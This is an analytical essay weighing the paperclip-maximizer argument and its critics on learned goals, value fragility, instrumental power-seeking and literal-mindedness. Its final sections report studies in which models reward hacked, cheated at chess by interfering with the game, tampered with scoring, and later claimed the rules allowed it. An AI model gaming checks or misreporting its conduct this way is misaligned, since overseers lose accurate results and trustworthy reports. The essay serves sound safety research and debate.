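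Both comparisons also leave out how much developers can put into a model. A dog's genes contain no concept of what people want from a dog, while current AI systems learn early in training what words like "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that this makes human concepts more likely, though not certain, to shape an AI's motives. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that an AI can understand what people value without caring about it. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of their supplement, gives the analogy that one can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk.

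*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that the book offers an extended metaphor instead of a theory that data could refute. The complaint is fair when applied to the book's strongest claim, that AI trained by anything like current methods would almost certainly end up with alien goals. Evolution is a single case, so it can show that this outcome is possible but not how often to expect it. The weaker claim, that a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct score, no longer depends on the analogy with evolution, because CoinRun shows it directly.

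### When a near miss becomes a total loss

Yudkowsky has long held that a goal very close to the one developers wanted isn't good enough. He compares human values to a telephone number, where getting one digit wrong doesn't connect you to someone similar to the person you meant to call. If training produces a close goal and that is good enough after all, the learned-goal reading is much less worrying.

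The danger grows with the amount of searching, as it did for the face detector. Suppose an AI's learned goal matches ours on all but one in a million plans, and those exceptions are worthless to us but score higher than any good plan. The AI draws some number of plans at random and carries out the one that scores highest.

| Plans the AI considers | Chance that it picks a worthless one |
|---|---|
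| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The AI's goal is equally close to ours in every row. Developers who tested the AI with 10,000 plans would most likely see nothing wrong, but the same goal in a system that searches 10 million plans would almost certainly lead to a worthless result.

But this depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose instead that the learned goal never misjudges any plan by more than 1 point, on a scale where the best plan is worth 100. The best plan then scores at least 99 by the learned goal. Whatever the AI picks must score at least as high, so it is really worth at least 98. This remains true if the AI searches every possible plan.

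Small errors in a goal are therefore harmless under any amount of optimization if they stay small everywhere. The premise requires a goal that is right about familiar things and wildly wrong about some unfamiliar ones. Learned goals could easily be like that, because training corrects mistakes only where examples reveal them. But this is an assumption about how networks generalize, and it doesn't follow from optimization alone.

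A worthless result also isn't always dangerous. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second network rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it generates enough plans, it will find one that exploits a quirk in the ratings, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. That plan would be useless, but Belrose and Pope see no reason why the highest-rated plan should involve hacking or blackmail, since the second network learned its ratings from ordinary medical plans. Their example covers a system that picks from a list, and it is less reassuring about one that works out for itself how to bring about whatever it rates highly.

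Carlsmith's doubts about fragility, like Grace's, begin with the differences between people. If every small difference in values became a catastrophe under extreme optimization, we would have to fear almost any other person's values as much as an AI's. One could accept this and conclude that nobody should optimize the universe for anything, or take it as a sign that something is wrong with the premise, since most of us don't think a future shaped by kind strangers would be worthless.

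He also asks what an AI's motives have to be good enough for. Perhaps we couldn't train any AI whose values would still look good after it had rearranged a galaxy to suit them. But an AI doesn't need such values to be safe if it won't try to rearrange the galaxy. It could have very odd tastes and still refuse to deceive people or to resist being switched off.

Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the refusal is itself something the AI learned, and may fail like anything else it learned. That is a serious reply, but developers would then need to make a few prohibitions hold in every situation where breaking one would be disastrous, rather than convey all of human value without error. This may still be very hard, particularly when the AI first becomes able to take over.

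### Why squiggles?

Even an AI with a worthless goal wouldn't necessarily fill space with tiny shapes. The argument that it would do so depends on what the AI can get from each kilogram of matter.

Suppose developers train an AI to make people happy, but it learns a proxy goal instead, which is to produce some pattern that was always present when people were happy. By accident, a particular arrangement of a million carbon atoms also has this pattern, so the AI gives one point to each happy person and one to each such arrangement. A person weighs about 70 kilograms and the arrangement about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ kilograms, so the AI can get far more points from the same mass by making the arrangements.

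| What the AI makes | Points per copy | Points per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Happy people, counting only their bodies | 1 | 0.014 |
| Happy people, with 100 tonnes each of housing, farmland and machinery | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Molecular patterns | 1 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Molecular patterns that score only a millionth as much | 0.000001 | 5 × 10¹³ |

Less than a millionth of a gram of the patterns would score as much as all eight billion people alive today. Even if each pattern scored only a millionth as much as a person, the patterns would still score more than a million billion times as much per kilogram. An AI with this goal would have no use for people once it could make the patterns, and once it had found the best pattern, it could do no better than to copy it.

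Something a little like this has happened to us. Our ancestors evolved a taste for sweetness because sweet food tended to be high in energy. Chemists have since found sucralose, which is about 600 times as sweet as sugar and easily satisfies that taste while giving us almost no energy. We haven't tried to make as much sucralose as possible, because we want many things besides sweetness, and a second spoonful in the same cup of coffee is worth less to us than the first.

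The table assumes that an AI, unlike us, values a billionth copy exactly as much as the first. Suppose instead that each doubling of something it cares about adds the same amount of value, and that it cares about both the patterns and real people, but a million times as much about the patterns. Its best choice would then be to give people about one millionth of its resources. If it controlled the sun's whole output, people's share would be some 20 million times as much power as humanity uses now. Under the table's scoring, people would get nothing, even from an AI that cared about them almost as much per kilogram as about the patterns.

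The scoring also has to depend on the object alone. An AI that wanted to win real chess tournaments, or to keep one particular machine running forever, would have no reason to make copies of anything. Guarding the machine might still take an alarming amount of matter, but the AI would use it to build defenses rather than squiggles.

This is why some people complain that nobody has argued why squiggles are more likely than anything else. A defender can reply that "squiggle" stands for whatever best satisfies a goal we can't predict, and that if the goal is about small things that add up, the result will probably look like meaningless clutter to us. This explains the word well but doesn't answer the complaint, because nobody has shown that training tends to produce goals of that kind. A preference for simple goals might support the defender's case a little. But the simple goal that the CoinRun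 network seemed to learn was to go right, which can't be satisfied by filling the universe with copies of something.

The threat to people doesn't depend on squiggles, since an AI that wanted giant clocks would need our land and energy just as much. But it would have to want clocks badly enough to take everything, and keep wanting more. The claim about tiny patterns doesn't show that it would.

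## Third reading: the story is a strawman

A strawman is a weak position that someone attacks in place of the one an opponent holds. Critics call the paperclip story a strawman because, they say, it describes no system anyone builds, so we shouldn't base our fears on it. Some people who do fear AI also call it a strawman, but they say the popular version misstates what they believe, so refuting it doesn't refute their view.

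The psychologist Steven Pinker is one of the best-known critics. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged him to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, but repeated that he finds most scenarios of AI doom preposterous. The first one he named was the paperclip maximizer that uses people's bodies as raw material. Alexander (2026) answered him point by point in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In November, Pinker (2026) began *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with a different scenario, from *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander had helped to write. In that scenario, an AI covers the prairies with factories and solar panels, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. The ending is much like that of the paperclip story, although nobody has told the AI to make paperclips.

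MIRI sums up its case in five points: AI won't stop improving at the human level, a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, building such a thing would be lethally dangerous, and governments could still prevent it. None of these points depends on someone giving a foolish order or an AI misunderstanding one. The defenders' complaint, which Yudkowsky has made for years, is therefore fair when aimed at people who dismiss the whole worry because no company would ask a superintelligence for paperclips.

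Pointing out that the popular version differs from the one Yudkowsky says he intended is much less effective against the better critics, because they attack assumptions that both versions share: that an AI's goal is separate from its abilities, that the goal could be almost anything, and that the AI would pursue it without limit.

### Goals and abilities that develop together

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the older arguments in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He accepted the orthogonality thesis and disagreed with people who say a superintelligence would be too clever to make paperclips. But he doubted that AI development would ever produce such a machine.

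In the classic picture, as Garfinkel described it, engineers make AI more and more intelligent while other people separately try to work out what goal to give it. If the engineers succeed before the others finish, disaster may follow. Garfinkel thought these were mostly the same job. A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it warms and cuts off the current at a certain temperature. The strip both makes the thermostat act as if it were trying to keep the room at that temperature and enables it to do so. Likewise, a system trained by reinforcement learning behaves almost at random at first, when it makes little sense to say that it has any goal. As it gets better at doing something, it begins to look as if it is trying to do it.

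Garfinkel's main example was a robot that cleans houses. Suppose that engineers write a reward that depends only on how little dust is left. In simulation, the robot throws away valuable objects because they are dusty and rips open the couch cushions to get at the dust inside. The engineers add a rule about what to throw away, but they can't write a line of code that separates trash from everything else in a house. To get a robot that anybody would want, they have to use methods that safety researchers work on, such as having people rate its behavior or letting it learn from watching a human cleaner. Garfinkel argued that engineers therefore can't build a superb cleaning robot before they know how to give it the right goal. Until then, the robot will keep damaging furniture, and long before it becomes a "superintelligent dust destroyer", they will notice that something is wrong.

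Garfinkel was also puzzled by Bostrom's examples of orders that go wrong, such as the one about making people smile. They show that something terrible can happen if an agent takes an English sentence literally and pursues it without common sense, but he wondered how anyone would train such an agent. If developers train it on recordings of people responding to requests, it will learn the ordinary interpretation, because that is how people respond. It will also learn that interpretation if they reward it when the person who made the request is happy with the result. He suggested that one way to get a literal-minded agent would be to train it on films where people horribly misinterpret requests.

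One reply is that deep reinforcement learning does produce agents that maximize reward, and that these can be as literal about reward as the AI in the story is about paperclips. The robot with the couch cushions is an example. The reply is correct about behavior, although Turner's point that an agent whose training selected for high reward needn't want reward still applies. The reply answers the charge that nothing in machine learning resembles the story, but not Garfinkel's claim that people would see the problem and stop, since he used the robot to make that claim.

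A stronger objection is that people may not see the problem. Garfinkel took this seriously and discussed an AI that plans cities, an example he credited to Christiano. A bad city plan is much harder to recognize than a torn couch. Engineers might improve their methods enough for the AI to act roughly as a good planner would, but not enough to make its goals right, and the plans might be too complicated for anyone to tell the difference. Garfinkel called this an "unhappy valley". He also acknowledged that somebody who wanted to cause destruction might carry on with the dust destroyer on purpose.

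Garfinkel also objected to the inference from "most possible goals would be disastrous" to "we will probably build something disastrous". Most possible ways to build an airplane leave at least one window open. With 100 windows, each open or closed, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and only one has every window closed. This is no reason to expect airlines to fly with open windows, because the people who build airplanes aim for that one combination. Belrose and Pope later made a similar argument with their network that learned to add. Garfinkel's version relies more on engineers noticing and correcting failures, so it is only as strong as their ability to notice them.

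One of his supporting observations is now out of date. In 2020 he said that systems usually became incompetent or random in unfamiliar settings, rather than competently pursuing something else. He mentioned that researchers at MIRI and elsewhere expected this to change as systems became more sophisticated, but said he didn't yet properly understand their argument. The CoinRun network, which skilfully ran past the coin to the end of the level, appeared the following year.

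### What models learn from human text

Garfinkel was speaking just before large language models came to dominate the field. Critics could then argue more directly that a system which learns from people will end up with goals like theirs. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, make this argument in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

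Salib and Goldstein distinguish a modest version of the orthogonality thesis from a strong one. The modest version is that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, so developers should work on both. On the strong version, an AI's goal is a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with our survival. They think the strong version doesn't fit a system that became intelligent mainly by imitating people. They expect such a system to pick up roughly human goals along with human ways of reasoning, and they say models mostly do seem to have vaguely human goals in conversation. They add that models became excellent at reasoning without turning into maximizers of anything, and they find it hard to imagine "Claude-4 or GPT-5 neurotically counting and recounting" the paperclips a user had asked for.

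It is hard to imagine, but partly because those models were used mostly for conversation, which offered few countable things to maximize. The argument helps explain why imitation should produce humanlike goals, but it is weaker as evidence that models never maximize.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge a limit to their argument. When they wrote in May 2025, developers had recently added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and developed strategies that human experts found strange. Salib and Goldstein warn that rewarding results may push newer models away from the human behavior that the first language models learned by imitation. The warning matters more now because this kind of training has become a much larger part of how developers make the leading models.

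Salib has also questioned the step in the story where the AI improves itself. An AI that builds a more powerful successor runs the same risk as we do, since the successor might not share its goals. An AI whose goal was a line of code could copy that line into the new system, but a trained network would have to solve the alignment problem before it could safely build a successor. This may slow an AI that cares about its goals, but it wouldn't stop one from improving itself in small steps, or a company from improving it.

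Salib and Goldstein don't conclude that humanlike AI would be safe, either. Humans themselves fight wars over scarce resources. They propose giving sufficiently capable AI systems some basic legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, so that humans and AI systems both have more to gain from cooperation than from violence.

Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics and complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn knowledge and values together. A model answers by picking plausible continuations of a text. Asked to complete "Killing innocent people is", it will answer "wrong", because that is what people write. It doesn't list all possible endings and then use a separate table of values to choose among them.

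He applies this to paperclips with an example in which a user asks a very capable model to design a system that maximizes paperclip production. The model considers new molecular techniques, including one that could in principle turn living tissue into paperclips. Heylighen thinks the model would still never suggest feeding people into the factory, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He puts the probability at zero, except perhaps if the model was trained on commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment.

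The exception is partly serious, since familiar stories about AI are probably why Claude Opus 4 named paperclips as its secret goal in work by Marks and colleagues. What counts as "plausible" depends on the kind of text a model infers it is continuing. Heylighen says that the training texts are highly unlikely to include plans for murder or embezzlement, but there are many crime novels, and their readers expect such plans. His further point, that people then train the model to give answers they approve of, is stronger.

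Heylighen also concedes that a model trying to help a user keep a job might dig up damaging information about the boss and use it for blackmail. He thinks developers can prevent this with guardrails, meaning training to reject unethical requests and actions. That concession is hard to reconcile with the zero, because if plausibility already ruled out unethical means to an innocent end, developers wouldn't need guardrails against them.

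Heylighen also argues that any strict maximizer, whatever its design, would have too many possibilities to consider. At each turn in chess there are about 30 possible moves, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences, too many for any computer to examine. The real world has far more possibilities. An AI trying to remove every obstacle to its paperclip production would have to consider hurricanes, termites, blackouts, nesting birds and software bugs. If it replaced its wooden parts with metal to keep out the termites, it would have to consider rust. Heylighen calls this the frame problem. He thinks living things escape it because their values guide them to what is relevant, while a machine with a single goal would lack that guidance.

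This argument would also prove that computers can't win at chess. Chess programs use a learned sense of which moves look promising instead of examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, and that sense concerns only winning at chess. A paperclip maximizer could learn what tends to matter for making paperclips in the same way. It would make mistakes and miss some of the termites, but to be dangerous it would only need a better plan than ours, not the best possible one. Heylighen makes a good case that an intelligent agent needs some way to judge relevance, but he hasn't shown that it needs human values to do so.

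### Who would put such a machine to work?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that a system as literal as the one in the story would never get far enough to do harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they imagine a robot sent to the store for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Organizations give a technology more important work only after it has done less important work reliably, so an AI without common sense would fail long before anyone trusted it with a steel industry.

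This argument is better than the usual one about a superintelligence being too clever to misunderstand, because it depends on what organizations do rather than on what the AI is like. It also covers Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a boat in a racing game that was rewarded for hitting targets along the course. The boat kept circling one area, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. They say reinforcement learning with a single objective over a long period is notorious for this, but they expect such agents to be useless more often than dangerous in open-ended situations.

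But the same essay has some awkward examples of testing. A company called Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well when the company tested it, then missed two-thirds of the cases in actual hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. The developers of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot evidently didn't expect long conversations, in which it behaved erratically. Narayanan and Kapoor use these cases to explain why cautious industries are slow to adopt AI, but in both cases the system passed its tests and people discovered what was wrong only after it was in use.

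A system that deliberately behaves well during tests is harder still to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deception, but they call it "a mere engineering problem". Developers can examine a model from the inside, use other AI systems to look for deception, and protect power grids and banks regardless of the model's goals. People who expect a superintelligence will answer that none of this works against a system far cleverer than the people and machines guarding it. The two sides disagree about how large the gap in ability will be and how fast it will open, and the paperclip story can't settle either question.

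They call the risk of a paperclip maximizer speculative, meaning that it may turn out to be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They don't claim that it is zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and better measurements settled which. The label is less dismissive than it sounds, because a speculative risk in this sense can be well worth investigating.

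### Thought experiments as evidence

Other critics object to the thought experiment as a method. In *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), the computer scientist Erik Larson argues that thought experiments like Bostrom's tell us less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears. He begins with famous earlier examples. The philosopher Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine the size of a mill and seeing only parts pushing other parts, with nothing to explain a perception. At 16, Einstein tried to picture what he would see if he kept pace with a ray of light.

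Einstein's question eventually led to a theory that physicists could test. People still argue about Leibniz's mill after three centuries because nobody has found an observation that would settle the argument. The paperclip maximizer seems to fall between the two. The story isn't evidence about any real machine, but experiments can test some of its claims, such as whether a trained system will sacrifice everything else to its goal.

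Pinker made a similar complaint in 2023, which *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted with some sympathy. He accused the field of starting with a couple of assumptions and adding "one dubious assumption after another". A long chain of assumptions does quickly become unlikely. If an argument has five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the conclusion is only 33% likely. At 50% per step, it falls to 3%. This is a good reason to distrust a detailed story but a weaker reason to dismiss the general worry, because an AI could get a bad goal in several ways, and the probabilities of separate routes add up.

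The programmer Maciej Cegłowski, an early critic, gave a good example of what a stronger argument would look like in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He recalled that physicists in 1945 had wondered whether the first atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety, and they could trust the answer because the laws governing nuclear reactions were fairly simple and well understood. Nobody has laws of that kind for minds, so a confident prediction that everything will be fine is as hard to justify as a confident prediction of doom.

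How much the method matters depends on what someone uses the story to prove. The story is a poor forecast, but as a counterexample to the claim that anything very intelligent must also be good, it only has to describe something possible. The strongest objections to this use are therefore that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer isn't possible, or that we have no reason to believe it is.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

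The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made such an argument in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021). They summarized the standard case in two premises:

1. AI may reach a superintelligent level, at which point people lose control of it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go along with any goal.

Together these premises seem to imply that an AI we can't control could have a goal that destroys us. Müller and Cannon think that the word "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the whole range of abilities that lets people run the world, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. General intelligence includes the ability to ask whether one's ends are worth pursuing. If we use the broad sense throughout, the second premise becomes doubtful, because an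 AI able to think about its goal might give it up. If we use the narrow sense throughout, they see no reason to believe the AI would become superintelligent in the way the first premise needs. They add that a merely instrumental AI could still do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

The mathematician Olle Häggström defended the standard argument in a reply the same year, *AI, Orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon Instrumental vs General Intelligence Distinction*. An AI that can think about its goal won't necessarily change it. A paperclip maximizer could read all of moral philosophy and understand why people think its goal is pointless, but it would still judge any change of goal by how many paperclips would result. The abilities it would need to defeat us, such as science, strategy and persuasion, are all ways of finding means to ends.

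Häggström seems to be right about the AI in the story. When people reconsider a goal, they judge it by something else they care about, as when a man gives up his career because he misses his children. The paperclip maximizer has no other value to judge its goal by. But a system that learned from human writing probably has many half-formed and conflicting values, more like a person's, so reflection could change its goals a good deal, though not necessarily for the better. Müller and Cannon's objection is therefore more interesting when applied to a language model than to the imaginary machine they were writing about.

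Pinker argues that people who worry about AI treat intelligence as a single quantity, running from animals through clever humans to an omniscient machine, when any real system is good at some problems and bad at others and can't know what it hasn't observed. Alexander replied that he needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. In 2022 the two had discussed models that couldn't give the number of trophies on a table after someone put down two and then another. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes. GPT-4 got the trophies right, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander also notes that the models that are best at translation tend to be the best at sonnets and political forecasting too, so their abilities are correlated, much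 as people's are.

Alexander has clearly won that exchange, which is about how capable AI can become. It doesn't settle whether AI would have a goal of its own, the other half of the paperclip story, because a model can improve at everything people ask of it without acquiring one.

### Would a random goal lead to a grab for power?

J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, tested the claim that an AI's goals would lead it to seek power in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He used decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, to ask which actions a perfectly rational AI with randomly chosen desires would tend to prefer.

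Gallow did find some tendencies, including one toward choices that leave more choices open later. Suppose an AI ranks four possible futures in random order. The left-hand door leads to one of them, and the right-hand door lets the AI pick any of the other three. Its favorite is equally likely to be any of the four, so it goes right three times out of four. With 99 futures behind the right-hand door, it would go right 99 times in 100. Gallow also found a tendency to prefer plans that leave less to chance, and a tendency to keep one's present desires, which Bostrom had predicted. He found no general tendency toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as survival and gathering resources. Salib and Goldstein report his verdict that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but comes nowhere near making catastrophe the default outcome.

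Gallow's position may be closer to Bostrom's than this suggests, since in practice money, computing power and being switched on are good ways to keep one's options open. Still, Gallow has shown that Bostrom's conclusion doesn't follow from rationality alone. An AI that prefers to keep its options open won't necessarily take everyone else's steel, since doing so could start a fight that closes off options. Whether it would depends also on its situation and on what else it wants.

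Random desires give the thesis a fair test in the abstract, but they are a problem for both sides because no developer picks an AI's desires at random. Garfinkel made the same point about the airplane windows. A trained AI could be much less inclined to seek power than Gallow's imaginary agent if its training taught it to respect other people's property, or much more inclined if its training rewarded it for finishing difficult tasks with whatever was available.

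### Companies as paperclip maximizers

Some writers think the story really describes companies. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's version, in which an AI built to pick strawberries covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang observed that companies already pursue growth and market share single-mindedly while ignoring the harm they cause, and suggested that technology executives fear such an AI because they imagine it behaving like their own businesses. The technology writer Nicholas Carr has also applied the paperclip story to companies. This may well explain why the story appeals to people, but it doesn't show whether the executives are wrong to be afraid. The comparison even supports the story in one respect, because it shows that understanding what people want doesn't always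 lead to doing it. The managers of a company that pollutes a river understand perfectly well that people want clean water. Unlike the imaginary AI, though, a company is limited by the people in it, who can object, resign or call the police.

### What would settle the matter

Whether the story is a strawman depends on facts about trained systems, and different facts matter for different versions of the story. The version with the foolish order requires an AI that takes its instructions literally. If models reliably work out what people mean and act on it, even when a literal reading would be easier or would earn a higher score, that version doesn't describe any system developers now make. Correct answers to questions about what people mean wouldn't be enough to show this, because the AI in the story could give them too.

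The version that Yudkowsky defends could be true even of a model that understands everyone perfectly. It requires training to leave the model with a lasting goal that nobody chose. A model that behaves oddly in one kind of test may only have a bad habit. But if it pursues the same unintended result in many different settings, and finds new means when people block the old ones, the critics are wrong to say that the story resembles nothing real, even if the goal has nothing to do with paperclips.

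Both versions also need the AI to pursue its goal without limit. Researchers can test for this by giving a model a task it could overdo and watching whether it stops when it has done enough, leaves other people's resources alone and lets people interrupt it. A model could have a stray goal and still stop, in which case the defenders would be right about where bad goals come from and the critics would be right that such goals don't imply the end of the world. The results could change as developers rely less on imitation and more on rewards for completing tasks, so a test of a chatbot from 2025 can't settle the question for an agent that works alone for days.

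## Do models trained on human data fail to grasp what people want?

A language model asked how to make a sad friend smile will suggest a visit or a joke, not paralysing the friend's face. In Bostrom's examples, an AI does what people said instead of what they meant, so models that usually do what people mean look like evidence against the misstated-goal reading. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI should take these models as evidence that alignment is easier than they had thought. They replied that he had misunderstood what they were worried about.

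### Barnett's argument and the replies

Barnett agreed that nobody at MIRI had expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values. He was writing about what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to find a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't solve this problem, because it might lie about them or not disclose them. Engineers need access to the function's outputs, so that they could in principle connect the function to a maximizer and get a benevolent AI.

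Barnett thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was well on the way to being such a function. He used an example from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Your mother is in a burning building, and you have a device that brings about whatever outcome you specify. You wish for her to be far from the centre of the building, and the device throws her out of it. You could add that she must survive, but you would also want her unhurt rather than badly burned, and a complete wish would have to cover everything else you value. If you describe several possible rescues to GPT-4, it will rank them much as you would, without needing the complete wish.

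This doesn't show that GPT-4 cares about people, and Barnett wrote that he wasn't claiming it did. He went further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he allowed that GPT-4's apparently ethical nature might be fake but found it more plausible that its training had generalized well.

Yudkowsky replied that getting human values into an AI's predictions is different from getting them into its preferences, and that MIRI had always meant the preferences. Soares's impression was that people had expected an AI to read Wikipedia, look at some humans and work out what they value, and that the hard part was making it care. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match humans at science in general.

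A commenter on Barnett's post argued that preferences might be harder to get right than beliefs. An AI that believes people enjoy being burned will make bad predictions, and training will correct it, but an odd preference needn't lead to any bad predictions. Another commenter thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what people say when asked, while MIRI meant something closer to what people would want after much longer and better-informed reflection. GPT-4 can report the first quite well, but it is hard to see how anyone would check its answers about the second.

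### What MIRI's writers had published

Barnett's best quotations date from 2016 and 2017. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse gets a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. But both quotations came after Bostrom's 2014 book, so they can't settle what the earlier texts claimed.

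The texts from before 2015 support both sides. Bensinger's genie of 2013 knows what people meant but doesn't care. MIRI defended the same position ten years later, and Bostrom's book takes it too. But Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the real problem was communication, and in 2013 he listed the complexity of human values among his reasons for thinking that a friendly AI would be harder to build than an unfriendly one. He would have had little reason to stress either point if he had expected trouble only in making an AI care.

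A comment from 2010 helps explain how Yudkowsky could hold both views. Somebody had written that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and he answered, "Well said." If that had been true, a machine that understood English would have arrived too late to help engineers state its goal. In a later review of Barnett's post, one LessWrong member recalled that the general view around 2007 was that a superintelligence could put human values into a convenient form, but would kill us first. Language models then learned to put human values into such a form, at least roughly, while people could still switch them off.

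Barnett is right that MIRI's writers expected it to be hard to state the goal, and that this has become much easier. MIRI's writers are also right that they had warned, well before 2015, of an AI that knows what we want and does something else. Barnett's conclusion that alignment is easier than they thought seems correct, but how much easier depends on how hard it is to make an AI care about what we want, and we can learn little about that from GPT-4's answers to questions.

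It is also doubtful that GPT-4's judgments would be safe to maximize, as some replies to Barnett pointed out. GPT-4 would judge the paperclip plan correctly but, like the imaginary face detector, it might misjudge stranger cases. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better judgment than an ordinary person's. That seems fair for a machine that gives advice, but a maximizer might also find outcomes that an ordinary person would misjudge.

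A year later Barnett restated his claim in terms of behavior, which made it easier to test. He wrote that around 2015 many people on LessWrong expected an AI to follow its stated goal rigidly to the logical extreme, but that language models usually carry out instructions the way the user meant them.

### Misunderstanding, disobedience and flawed scores

Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to speed up a slow program, and a timer measures the result. An agent that misunderstood might speed up the wrong program and, if asked, would say it had done what she wanted. An agent that understood might still tamper with the timer, and then admit that she wouldn't have wanted that. A clearer request would help the agent that misunderstood, but it might not stop the other from tampering.

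A flawed score is a different kind of failure, because it shapes how the agent learns to behave. Perhaps its developers trained it on thousands of tasks scored by a timer, and tampering with the timer often earned full marks. The agent could then know what the manager wants and still tamper with it. She can't fix this by rewording her request, because the mistake is in a score that somebody else wrote months earlier.

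A simple way to tell whether a model misunderstood the user or disobeyed is to ask it what the user wanted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this in 2025. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models from several developers got impossibly high scores by reward hacking, which means they exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the task instead of solving the problem. OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of tasks. One likely reason is that o3 could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user intended such behavior, and it answered no each time.

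Better wording didn't reliably help either. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports a test in which a model reward hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt and 95% of the time when the prompt asked for only methods the task's designer likely intended. The increase may well be chance, since with 20 runs of each prompt it would be the difference between 16 and 19 hacked runs. But if the model had been cheating because it didn't realize what the designer wanted, the rate should have fallen sharply.

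A 2025 study by Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, comes closer to the paperclip story. They told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 11%, by interfering with the game instead of finding better moves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had not had the same training in step-by-step reasoning, tried this only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

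Here the instruction did leave something out, because nobody had told the models to win fairly. In one game, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to beat the chess engine, not necessarily in a fair game. It couldn't have drawn that distinction without some idea of what people normally mean by winning at chess. However, the game was hopeless, and a person might also have taken the instruction as permission to look for a workaround.

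### Cheating in 2026

Newer models still cheated, though the evidence that they always knew they were cheating is weaker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. These are probably underestimates because the monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

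When AISI asked the models about their actions afterwards, they said the actions were wrong less than half the time. Often they described what they had done and said that the rules allowed it. AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules, so misunderstanding may still play a part. But a human contestant might also misunderstand the limits of a hacking exercise. And in some runs, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then did it.

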